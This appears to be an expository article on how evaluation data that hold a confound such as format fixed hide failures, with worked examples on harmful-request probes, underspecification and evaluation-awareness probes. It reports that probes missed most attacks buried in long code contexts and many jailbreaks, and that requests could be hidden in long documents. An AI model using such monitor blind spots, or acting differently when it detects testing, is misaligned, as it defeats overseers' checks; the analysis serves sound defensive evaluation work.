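# Confounds that evaluation data hold fixed, and how learned models fail when they vary

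## What it means for test data to hold a confound fixed

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on examples whose right answers they know, and use its score to predict how well it will do in use. This prediction is reliable only to the extent that the test examples resemble the inputs the model receives later. Sometimes a feature that has nothing to do with the right answer, such as a text's length, layout, topic or tone, takes a single value in every test example but many values in use. The model can then fail on all the values missing from the test without any effect on its score.

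Suppose a company wants to detect harmful requests to its chat assistant, such as requests for help breaking into someone else's computer. Its engineers build a detector and test it on 1,000 single-sentence English questions, half of them harmful. The detector classifies 98% correctly. The company then switches it on, and customers paste in contracts and log files, or chat for an hour before they ask for anything. The test measured accuracy only on single-sentence questions, so the company doesn't know how accurate the detector is on pasted documents or long chats.

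A confound is a feature of the input that should not affect the right answer but that a model may use. Format is the confound here, because a request for break-in tools is harmful whether it stands alone or comes at the end of a forty-page document. (In causal inference, the word has a narrower meaning, roughly a common cause that makes two other things look related.) A shortcut is a rule that uses a confound, instead of the property of interest, to predict the label, which is the right answer for an example. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists the three terms in its title and "Clever Hans behaviour" as names that researchers use loosely for one problem. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's face. The survey also notes that which features are irrelevant depends on the task. The background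 of a photograph is a confound when sorting birds by their bodies, but it is relevant when sorting them by habitat.

### Four cells, two of them empty

A table of class labels against confound values makes the problem easier to see. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) labels every example with its class and its confound value and treats each combination as a group, so two classes and two confound values give four groups. This grouping is a simplification, because someone has to choose the length that separates short texts from long ones, and because pasted documents differ from questions in several ways at once.

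The company's test set looks like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence question | 500 | 500 |
| Pasted document or long chat | empty | empty |

Format is a fixed confound in these data: it takes one value throughout the evaluation and several in deployment. Now suppose that the engineers had instead taken their harmful examples from a published list of questions and their harmless ones from documents that customers had pasted in:

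| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence question | 500 | empty |
| Pasted document or long chat | empty | 500 |

Format varies this time, but it always changes with the label, so the pairing between the two stays fixed. This makes format an aligned confound. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) describes the same situation in training data as a perfect spurious correlation, in which some groups are absent.

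The rule "flag every single-sentence question and pass everything else" ignores what the text asks for, yet it classifies all 1,000 examples in the second table correctly. If each of the four cells held 500 examples, the rule would still correctly flag the 500 harmful questions and pass the 500 harmless documents, but it would also flag 500 harmless questions and miss 500 harmful documents. Its accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. A dataset in which every value of the confound occurs with every label has a crossed design.

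Real classifiers come close to these round numbers. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), a classifier meant to separate test prompts from ordinary user prompts is right about 99% of the time on the two aligned cells, but about 51% of the time when all four cells count equally. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a related weakness in detectors of harmful requests. They scored above 98% on data like their training data, but they also flagged most harmless rewrites that kept the original sentence pattern, such as a request about bread instead of a bomb.

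An aligned confound can have two origins, which *Navigating Shortcuts* calls world-induced and sampling-induced. The link is world-induced if, for example, people who paste in contracts really do mean harm less often than people who type one-line questions. It is sampling-induced if it exists only because the engineers drew the data from two dissimilar sources. A world-induced link may partly survive into deployment, so a shortcut based on it degrades more slowly than one based on a sampling-induced link, which has no reason to survive.

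The problem is less obvious when the confound is fixed, because the test does catch the crude format rule, which flags all 1,000 questions and scores 50%. The test doesn't catch detectors that judge single-sentence questions correctly but treat all documents alike. One that passes every document unexamined scores 100% on the company's test. Over four equally filled cells it scores 75%, and it misses every harmful document. One that flags every document gets the same two scores, but all its errors are false alarms. Both get the same test score as a detector that works everywhere, and adding more single-sentence questions would not separate the three.

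A mixed rule of this kind can easily come from the training data. If the engineers trained the detector on documents that were nearly all harmless, it may have learned that documents are safe, and a test without documents would not exercise that half of the rule. So a test that holds a confound fixed can hide that the confound was aligned with the label in training. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned position. A rule based on shape, or on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), would have passed the first test equally well.

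Format can also come from a wrapper, which is text that evaluators often put around a task to present it in a certain way, such as an exam question or an ordinary request. If every task has the same wrapper, the wrapper is a fixed confound too.

### How a detector produces a score, and how people grade it

Many of the detectors in this field are probes, which are small classifiers, usually linear, that read a property from a language model's activations. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Real lists have thousands of entries, but suppose one has three: 0.5, 1.5 and −1.0. A linear probe with weights 1, 2 and 0.5 gives it a score of 0.5 + 3.0 − 0.5 = 3.0. Training finds weights that give high scores to harmful examples and low scores to harmless ones. Engineers then choose a threshold, perhaps 1, and the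 probe flags any input that scores above it.

A prompt has many tokens, so the probe has to combine their scores, and a simple linear probe averages them. If a harmful question has 20 tokens that score 3 each, the average is 3 and the probe flags the prompt. If the same question appears in a document with 1,980 other tokens that score −1 each, the average is (60 − 1,980) / 2,000 = −0.96, and the probe does not flag the prompt.

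Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes that detect requests for help with cyber attacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn chats, but set the thresholds on short prompts alone. The averaging linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks. It missed 99.13% of attacks placed among whole code repositories and flagged only 0.5% of harmless long prompts, so it behaved much like the invented detector that passes every document. A variant that keeps the highest running average missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, but it flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts and 75.41% of harmless conversations about security.

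Two of their more elaborate probes learn which tokens to weight. On short attacks, one missed 9.98% and the other 8.58%, so a test using only short prompts would have rated them about equal. On long attacks, the first missed 87.88% and the second 3.03%.

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags at a given threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If the company's detector flagged 490 of the 500 harmful questions and 10 of the 500 harmless ones, its detection rate was 98% and its false-positive rate 2%. Neither rate depends on how common harmful requests are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Among 100,000 requests of which 100 are harmful, the same detector would raise 98 true alarms and 1,998 false ones. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they therefore counted a false alarm on ordinary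 traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. It needs no threshold, and chance is 0.5. If three harmful requests score 9, 8 and 4, and three harmless ones score 5, 3 and 1, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a threshold of 6, the detector catches two of the three harmful requests and flags none of the harmless ones.

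Even when a probe's AUROC is good, a change of format can make its threshold wrong. Suppose that pasting any request into a document adds 4 to its score. The harmful requests now score 13, 12 and 8, and the harmless ones 9, 7 and 5. The AUROC on documents is still 8/9 because the order is the same, but the old threshold of 6 now flags two of the three harmless requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports both effects in real probes for harmful requests. The AUROC stayed similar when the researchers moved a probe from a base model to models derived from it, but a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

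Calibration data are the data that developers use after training to make such adjustments. Their main uses are setting an alarm threshold, as above, correcting stated confidence, and guiding compression. If a model's stated confidence is 90% on 200 questions but it answers only 140 correctly, developers lower that confidence to 70%. In compression, a small sample of text helps them decide which of the model's internal weights they can delete (pruning) or store with less precision (quantization). Calibration data can hold a confound fixed in any of these uses, just as test data can. Reference data, by contrast, are the examples from which engineers build a detector's score, such as a stored set of harmless prompts that the detector compares with each new prompt.

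### Covariate shift, leakage and attacks

Research on changing data has its own names for the two cases, although it mostly compares training data with test data, where the worry here is about test data and deployment. *Change is Hard* (2023) speaks of attribute generalization when an attribute is missing from the training data and present in the test data, and of spurious correlations when an attribute goes with the label in training only. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, put numbers on a similar pair. Write p and q for the two datasets, z for a value of the confound and y for a label. For a confound with a few separate values, their definitions come to:

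- Diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over the values z that only one of the datasets contains.
- Correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ |p(y given z) − q(y given z)|, with the outer sum over the values z that both contain and the inner sum over the labels y.

Let p be the company's test and q a deployment in which all four cells are equally common. With the fixed confound, the test contains no documents, while half of the deployment inputs are documents, so diversity shift is ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. Correlation shift is zero, because half of the single-sentence questions are harmful in both. With the aligned confound, diversity shift is zero and correlation shift is 0.5. Ye and colleagues separated the two shifts because most of the training methods they compared, all meant to make models robust to new data, beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of dataset.

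Covariate shift is any change in the mix of inputs while the right answer to each input stays the same. Moving from questions to documents is an extreme case. In an ordinary case, the test includes both formats. Suppose the test is 90% questions and 10% documents, the detector is right on 95% of the questions and 60% of the documents, and deployment turns out to be 40% questions and 60% documents. The detector scores 91.5% on the test but will be right about 74% of the time in use. The engineers can calculate this in advance by reweighting the scores for the two formats. They can't do this when the test holds format fixed, because a test containing only questions gives them no score for documents.

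Data leakage, in its narrow sense, means that information from the test gets into training, as when 200 of the company's 1,000 test questions also appear in the training set. Removing the duplicates fixes the leak, but every remaining question is still exactly one sentence long. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define leakage more broadly, as any spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Their taxonomy includes test sets that do not represent the population of interest, such as those in a study of autism prediction that left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. By that definition, both of the company's test sets would count as leaky. The narrow sense is more useful for distinguishing leakage from a confound that training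 and test data share, because a clean split between them does not remove the confound.

A deliberate attack differs in that somebody picks the inputs, or tampers with the data, to make the model fail. An attacker can plant a spurious correlation in the training set (data poisoning) or disguise a request so that the detector passes it (one form of jailbreak). Kramár and colleagues scored jailbreaks separately from long prompts, and the averaging linear probe missed 70.48% of a set of known jailbreaks. The customers who paste in contracts expose the gap unintentionally, through ordinary use, though anyone who notices that the detector passes long documents could start hiding requests in them.

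## Why a test cannot detect reliance on a factor that never varies in it

Suppose the confound Z takes only one value, z0, in the test. In the company's case, Z is format and z0 is the single-sentence question. If two detectors, f and g, give the same answer to every input with Z = z0, they answer every test item alike and get the same score, however many items the test has. They may still disagree on every input with any other value of Z.

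The same reasoning applies to anything else the engineers might compute from the answers, such as the error rate by topic. It also applies to cross-validation, in which they repeatedly train on one part of their data and test on another, because both parts contain only questions. It still applies when Z is the wording of a prompt.

### How far accuracy can fall

A test score does put some limits on accuracy in use. Suppose that a share q of deployment inputs has another value of Z and that the rest resemble the test. If a is accuracy on the test and b is accuracy on the kinds of input that the test leaves out, then

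accuracy in use = (1 − q)·a + q·b

The test gives no information about b, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Accuracy in use therefore lies between (1 − q)·a and (1 − q)·a + q. If the detector scores 98% on the test, and 30% of requests in use come in documents or long chats, the limits are 0.7 × 0.98 = 0.686 and 0.686 + 0.3 = 0.986.

Adding test questions makes the estimate of a more precise but gives no information about b. With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error on a is about 0.9 percentage points, which widens the limits on accuracy in use to 0.680 and 0.992. With 100,000 questions, the limits are 0.685 and 0.987. Making the test a hundred times as large therefore narrows the range only from 31 points to 30. If the engineers instead label 100 inputs drawn at random from the documents and long chats in real traffic, they can estimate b to within about 10 points and accuracy in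 use to within about 3.

Real detectors can end up near either limit. If 30% of attacks were buried in code repositories, the overall detection rate would lie between 63% and 93% for one of the two more elaborate probes that Kramár and colleagues built, and between 64% and 94% for the other. At the rates the researchers measured on such attacks, the first probe would detect 67% of all attacks and the second 93%.

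Economists study problems of this kind as partial identification, where data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a range but not to a single number. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain at any sample size. One of his main examples is a survey with missing answers. The population quantity he wants to estimate is a weighted sum of a known part and an unknown part, as in the formula above, with missing answers in place of documents.

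Such ranges are often too wide to be very useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that Cochran considered them for surveys with missing data in 1953 and abandoned them for that reason. A range of 69% to 99% does little to help a company decide whether to launch. The engineers can narrow it only by collecting documents or making assumptions about them. If they assume that the detector does at least as well as a coin toss on documents, the lower limit rises to 83.6%. If they assume that it does as well on documents as on questions, the range narrows to a single figure, 98%, which they would probably have quoted anyway. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off that Manski describes in his "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

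### Overlap

The company's test violates a condition known in causal inference as overlap, or positivity. To estimate a drug's effect, researchers need every kind of patient to have some chance of receiving it. If doctors never gave the drug to anyone over 80, researchers can't learn from the records what it does at that age. A test meets the condition if every kind of input that occurs in deployment has some chance of appearing in the test.

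Reweighting depends on this condition. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) assumes positivity and estimates a model's error in deployment by multiplying each loss by the input's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the source data. In the earlier example, where documents made up 10% of the test but 60% of deployment, each document counts 0.6/0.1 = 6 times and each question 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 times. If the test has no documents, their weight is undefined because its denominator is zero, and there are no document losses to multiply. Reweighted versions of conformal prediction, a method for setting alarm thresholds with a statistical guarantee, also divide by zero in this case.

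The company could let the detector refuse to judge some inputs and pass them to a person. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) gives the limits of this approach when the detector must judge at least a share β of all inputs, and at most a share α of those judgments may be wrong. In the simplest case, where the detector makes no mistakes on familiar inputs, it can meet both requirements only if the unfamiliar share q is at most 1 − (1 − α)β, regardless of sample size. With α = 5% and β = 80%, the limit is 24%, below the company's 30%. Familiar inputs make up only 70% of the total, so to reach 80% the detector must also judge some unfamiliar inputs, equal to 10% of the total. If it gets all of those wrong, its error rate is 0.1/0.8 = 12.5%.

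### Training methods with nothing to act on

Engineers who suspect that format matters might try to train the detector to ignore it, but most methods for doing this need data in which format varies.

Group-robust training selects the model with the lowest average loss on its worst group, an objective that *Change is Hard* writes as a minimum over models of the maximum average loss over groups. In practice, the maximum can only cover groups that have examples in the data. If the data contain no harmful documents, the engineers can't compute the detector's loss on harmful documents, so that loss has no influence on training, however high it would be. Giving extra weight to rare groups doesn't help when a group has no examples, because any multiple of zero is zero.

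Invariant risk minimization uses several environments, which are datasets whose confounds may relate to the label in different ways. It looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. If harmful requests are mostly long in one environment and mostly short in another, length fails this check. If every environment contains only single-sentence questions, format never varies, so the method cannot check it. If harmful requests are questions and harmless ones are documents in every environment, format passes the check even though it is a confound.

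*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves how much variation the method needs. For linear models, it needs more training environments than there are environmental features, which are features whose link with the label is unstable. Otherwise, a classifier that uses only these features can have a lower training loss than the best invariant classifier. For non-linear models, the method fails unless the training environments roughly cover the possible ones. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that several classifiers may be invariant, and that the one that does best on the training environments may do badly in a new one.

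Other methods train a model to represent questions and documents so similarly that nobody could tell which is which from the representation. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) derives a bound on the error of such models, but the bound is uninformative when the two sets of representations don't overlap.

### Why models learn shortcuts

The argument so far shows only that the company's detector could depend on format. When the confound is aligned, we have a statistical reason to expect that it does. Format then predicts the label perfectly in the training data, while the wording of a request is sometimes ambiguous. A procedure that minimizes training error will use the better predictor if it can.

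Neural networks also have a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple rules over complicated ones. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which networks relied more on easy features than on harder ones that predicted the label better.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe this as a problem of compressing data. The ideal learner in their theory picks the rule with the lowest total cost:

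total cost = L + N·D

A rule's total description length is L + ND bits, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose a format rule has L = 100 and D = 0.5, while a rule about meaning has L = 2,100 and D = 0.1. The format rule has the smaller total up to N = 2,000/0.4 = 5,000 examples, and after that the rule about meaning does. But if format is fully aligned with the label, the format rule has D = 0, and its total stays smaller however many examples of the same kind are added.

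Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each digit had a colour that was loosely correlated with the answer and a watermark that hinted at the environment it came from. The researchers calculated how much data it should take for the networks to switch from one feature to another, then trained networks on datasets of many sizes. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. In one version of the task, more data moved the networks from colour to the shape of the digit. In another, it moved them from shape to the watermarks, which were harder to learn but predicted the label better. More data can therefore lead networks to drop a crude shortcut and later adopt a subtle one. The images were artificial, and the networks switched gradually rather than at a single point, as the theory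 assumes.

Simplicity bias can also help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two training algorithms on images of digits in which a pixel gives away the label. SGD, the standard algorithm, has a strong simplicity bias, while Muon learns features more evenly. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit itself was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

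A fixed confound does not encourage a shortcut in this way. If the training data also contain only questions, a rule about documents does not affect the training error, so how the detector treats documents can depend on accidents of training.

### Equally accurate models that diverge

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed how much such accidents can matter. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trace the problem to "a lack of positivity", the missing overlap described above.

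One of the simplest examples in "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" is a model of an epidemic with a transmission rate β per day and an infectious period of D days. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and only this difference can be estimated from early case counts. It is 0.2 when β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also when β = 0.7 and D = 2. But an infected person passes the disease to β × D others, which is 3 in the first epidemic and 1.4 in the second, so the two peak at very different heights. In the paper's simulation, parameters that fit the early data equally well predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

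Researchers retrained the same neural network repeatedly, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed. The copies scored about equally on the ordinary test. The researchers then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, averaged 75.9% on the standard ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The score on ordinary photographs did not predict which copies would score best on the pixelated ones.

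Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, all trained the same way, varied more in AUROC on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The smaller number of those images did not easily explain the difference. This is close to the company's situation, with cameras in place of formats. Copies of the language model BERT trained to judge how similar two sentences are had test scores between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

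Disagreement between copies shows that models can pass the ordinary test and still behave differently, but agreement shows much less, because fifty copies trained on the same data may all have learned the same shortcut. This is especially likely with an aligned confound, which biases every copy the same way.

### When more data can settle the question

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) consider two candidate rules that differ by ε (a root-mean-square average) within the range that the data cover. Given only n measurements with random noise of size σ, no method can guarantee picking the right rule with a probability above Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.001 and σ = 0.1, this limit is 69% for 10,000 measurements and almost 100% for a million. With ε = 0, it is 50% for any n, which is no better than guessing.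 So a very large sample can help if the confound varies a little in the data, but not if it is fixed.

The researchers also trained two identical networks to reproduce a sine wave between −π and π. One received x as its input and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an average error of 0.3% in that interval. Between π and 3π, the error was 155.9% for the network that received x and still 0.3% for the other. The second network did better because the researchers had built the assumption that the curve repeats into its inputs.

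*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) gives two more general results. If the learner chooses from a finite set of rules and every input has some chance of appearing in training, enough data will let it generalize to any deployment distribution. If some inputs have no chance of appearing, there are cases in which every learner fails on some target rule at every sample size, even though the training distribution covers infinitely many inputs.

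No dataset can cover all possible text, but weaker conditions are sometimes enough. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that a rule that depends on few features carries over to new data if the old and new data overlap enough on the features that really matter and on those the rule uses, even if they differ arbitrarily on everything else. A detector that uses only the meaning of a request could therefore be safe on documents, as long as similar meanings occur in both formats. But to apply the theorem, the engineers have to know which features the detector uses, and they can't learn that from the test score.

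*Into the danger zone* (2026) gives guarantees well beyond the training range for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in a small region determine them everywhere. Harmfulness is not smooth in this way, since changing one word can make a harmless request harmful.

### Whether pretraining already solves the problem

Many modern detectors build on a language model whose pretraining data included contracts, log files and conversations. One could object that format is fixed only in the small dataset the company added at the end of training, and that the model had already learned to handle other formats.

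In the synthetic experiments of *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), models pretrained on more diverse data had lower error on data from a new distribution. As a mechanism, Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining can make a robust rule easier to learn, so that a model needs less task-specific data to favour it over a shortcut.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, find that the benefit of pretraining depends on the kind of confound. They prove that the final weights in logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, are the sum of a part determined by the training data and a part kept from the starting weights, in directions along which the data never vary. Suppose a classifier has one weight for meaning and one for format, and the format input is 0 for questions and 1 for documents. When it trains only on questions,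 every adjustment to the format weight is multiplied by zero, so that weight keeps its starting value. The classifier treats documents like questions if pretraining left the weight at 0, but if pretraining left it at −4, every document scores 4 points lower and the classifier misses many harmful ones.

Their experiments with altered ImageNet photographs fit this account. When the new images were upside down or had a tint that the training images lacked, pretrained models did clearly better than their ordinary accuracy would predict. When a tint was correlated with the label in the training images but not in the new ones, pretraining gave almost no advantage, even when the researchers varied the strength of the correlation. So pretraining can help with a fixed confound, but it does little against a shortcut that works on the later training data.

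Pretraining on a much larger dataset only partly helps with a confound that the test data hold fixed. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their pixelation test on 30 copies of BiT, an image classifier pretrained this way. Average accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. The standard deviation fell from 2.4 to 0.8 points, but was still about eight times as large as on ordinary photographs.

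Pretraining can also supply the wrong assumption. Aguilar and colleagues gave TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, data from a sine wave and then from a polynomial that nearly matches it between −π and π. The model continued both as a sine wave. Its error beyond that interval was 8.9% for the real sine wave and 99.8% for the polynomial.

The objection therefore assumes two things about the particular task: the model represents harmfulness in much the same way in questions and in documents, and the detector uses that representation in both. Varied pretraining makes the first assumption more plausible but doesn't guarantee the second. Kramár and colleagues' probes all read the activations of Gemini, whose pretraining was certainly not limited to short prompts. Those activations contained the information needed to detect long attacks, but of the two probes that did about equally well on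 short attacks, only one used it well.

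## Counting prompts as well as items: how much of a score belongs to the model

Evaluators usually sample many test items but put them all in the same prompt template. The margin of error they report with the average score therefore accounts for the choice of items but not the choice of template.

Psychologists met the same problem in experiments with words. Suppose a researcher times 50 volunteers as they read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and the nouns take less time. These nouns may have been shorter or more common than the verbs. Testing 5,000 volunteers would give a precise average for those 40 words but wouldn't show whether the difference holds for other nouns and verbs. The psychologist Herbert H. Clark named this mistake in the title of a 1973 article, "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers were treating their volunteers as a sample from a population, but their words as the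 whole population. Clark argued that words have peculiarities just as people do, and proposed statistical tests that treat both as samples.

In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson tried several statistical tests on simulated experiments. In extreme cases, tests that allow for only one of the two kinds of variation found nonexistent effects at least ten times as often as they should, which is at least half the time if the intended rate is 5%. Separate analyses for people and words are an improvement, but *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, which covers the same problem in brain imaging, explains that they still don't keep false positives at the intended rate. Doing that requires a single model that treats both people and words as samples.

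### Splitting the variance of a score

Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues set out generalizability theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). The theory treats each choice in a measurement, such as the prompt or the items, as a facet, and estimates how much each facet contributes to the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean).

Imagine that several models answer every item under every prompt. Some of the variance comes from models that do better overall, some from easier prompts and some from easier items. The rest comes from interactions, as in this invented case:

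| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Both models average 0.65, and so do both prompts, so all the variance is interaction between model and prompt. The model that scores higher under one prompt scores lower under the other. If the second prompt had instead lowered both models' scores by 0.10, the ranking would have stayed the same.

For a study that compares models using k prompts and n blocks of items, the reliability of the comparison is

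reliability = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mw/k + σ²mi/n + σ²res/kn)

- σ²m is the variance between models, after averaging each model over all the prompts and items that the study could have used.
- σ²mw is the interaction between model and wrapper, or how much the differences between models change from one prompt to another.
- σ²mi is the interaction between model and item block.
- σ²res is what remains, including random noise.

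Averaging over k prompts divides the prompt interaction by k, and averaging over n blocks divides the item interaction by n. A reliability of 1 means new prompts and new items would reproduce the differences between models exactly, and 0 means those differences came entirely from the choice of prompts and items. The formula leaves out effects that raise or lower all models equally. Reporting a model's absolute level requires adding them to the denominator, which lowers the reliability.

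Suppose the four components are 1, 8, 1 and 0. With one prompt and one block of items, the reliability is 1/(1 + 8 + 1) = 0.10. With one prompt and unlimited items, it rises only to 1/9, or 0.11. With ten prompts and one block, the reliability is 1/(1 + 0.8 + 1) = 0.36. Unlimited prompts with one block would give 0.50, because the item interaction remains.

These figures assume that the evaluators want to draw conclusions about prompts they did not use. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, works through the alternative for a writing exam with three essay prompts and two raters. The reliability is 0.74 if the prompts are treated as a sample, and 0.88 if the examiner cares only about those three. In the second case, differences in how well students handle these prompts count as part of what the exam measures, but the examiner can no longer infer anything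 about other prompts. The same change raises the reliability for the invented components, with one prompt and one block, from 0.10 to 0.90. Evaluators who always reuse one wrapper would see nearly the same ranking each time they drew new items, and could easily conclude that they had a reliable measure of the models.

### Thirty-six wrappers around the same tasks

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applied this theory to probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Safety tests would be misleading if a model recognised them and adjusted its behaviour. To build a probe, researchers average a model's activations over prompts explicitly framed as evaluations and subtract the average over prompts that resemble ordinary use. The difference is a direction that works like the weights of a linear probe. They then measure how well this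 direction separates test prompts from ordinary ones in another dataset. The score is the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer, so 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect separation.

The method doesn't specify which words should announce the evaluation. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, which gives 36 pairs, and put them around identical task text. The main experiment used four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight language models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Three of the 36 pairs share an evaluation framing, in which an oversight team watches a supervised trial, and differ only in the deployment framing:

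| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service answering an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first pair would report that larger models are more aware of being tested, and one who chose the third would report the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

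Correlations over four points are often noise, and sign changes alone are weak evidence. Noël calculates that if each slope were random, all six evaluation framings would still produce slopes of both signs with a probability of 0.83. Better evidence comes from splitting the scoring items into random halves and fitting each wrapper's slope separately on each half. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776, equivalent to 0.874 for the full set of items. So the slopes are mostly reproducible on new items, and the wrapper determines them.

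The directions follow the same pattern. Two directions built with the same wrappers on different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. With different wrappers, the similarity was 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees.

The model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The usual design, with one wrapper and one sample of items, had a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited items would raise the reliability only to 0.021, because the interaction between model and wrapper was 13.4 times as large as the one between model and item. Unlimited wrappers with the same item sample would raise it to 0.541. The average over all 36 wrappers had a reliability of only 0.257. The 36 pairs reuse the same twelve framings, so a calculation that treated them as unrelated prompts would more than double that figure.

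A common reliability target is 0.80, but no number of wrappers would reach it given the measured differences between the Qwen2.5 models. Noël's estimate of about nine wrappers charitably assumes that the models really differ as much as their published scores suggest. Those scores span 0.102, while the same four models' averages over the 36 wrappers span 0.023. A stricter calculation, which treats evaluation and deployment framings as separate facets, gives 56 evaluation framings.

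Besides wording, the method involves choices that published descriptions omit, such as which layers count, whether to drop blank tokens before averaging, and which line-ending characters the prompt file uses. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the published description. When the analysis included the choice of version as a facet, that choice accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component.

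### Scores that need no knowledge of evaluation

A second problem is the dataset that supplies the scores, which has 400 prompts. The "testing" half is synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" half is real users' requests, so format is an aligned confound, much as it was in the data on which Devbunova's classifier first looked so accurate. Noël trained a surface baseline on word counts alone, and it separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Length alone gave 0.595, and word counts with shuffled labels gave about 0.515. Words such as "choice" and "choices" pointed to a test, and words such as "write" and "message" to ordinary use.

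This does not prove that the probes use format, because the word-count classifier, unlike the directions, learned from the dataset's own labels. But any direction that happens to be related to format or source will also separate the classes.

Noël therefore measured how well a direction scores when it contains no information about evaluation, adapting what probing researchers call a control task. One of the earlier studies had built its direction from 204 pairs of prompts by averaging the difference in activations within each pair. Noël kept the pairs but reversed the sign of each difference at random, so that the average no longer distinguished evaluation from deployment. The resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the published values.

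Random directions score this well partly because the statistic ignores the sign of the separation and uses the best of dozens of layers, which makes their expected score higher than zero. The two classes also differ in so many ways that an arbitrary direction captures some of the difference. Random directions had an average AUROC of about 0.6 at a single layer.

The comparison covers four models and two placements of the instructions in the prompt, since the earlier study's code contained both and did not record which one produced the published numbers. With the instructions in the system prompt, one model scored more than two standard deviations above its content-free directions. With them in the user's message, two other models did. No model exceeded that threshold with both placements. For the 7B model, the published score was 0.190, while content-free directions averaged 0.220 and 0.203.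 Some of the directions may well carry information about evaluation, and Noël doesn't rule this out, but a published score on this dataset isn't enough to show it.

### Two earlier studies, reanalysed

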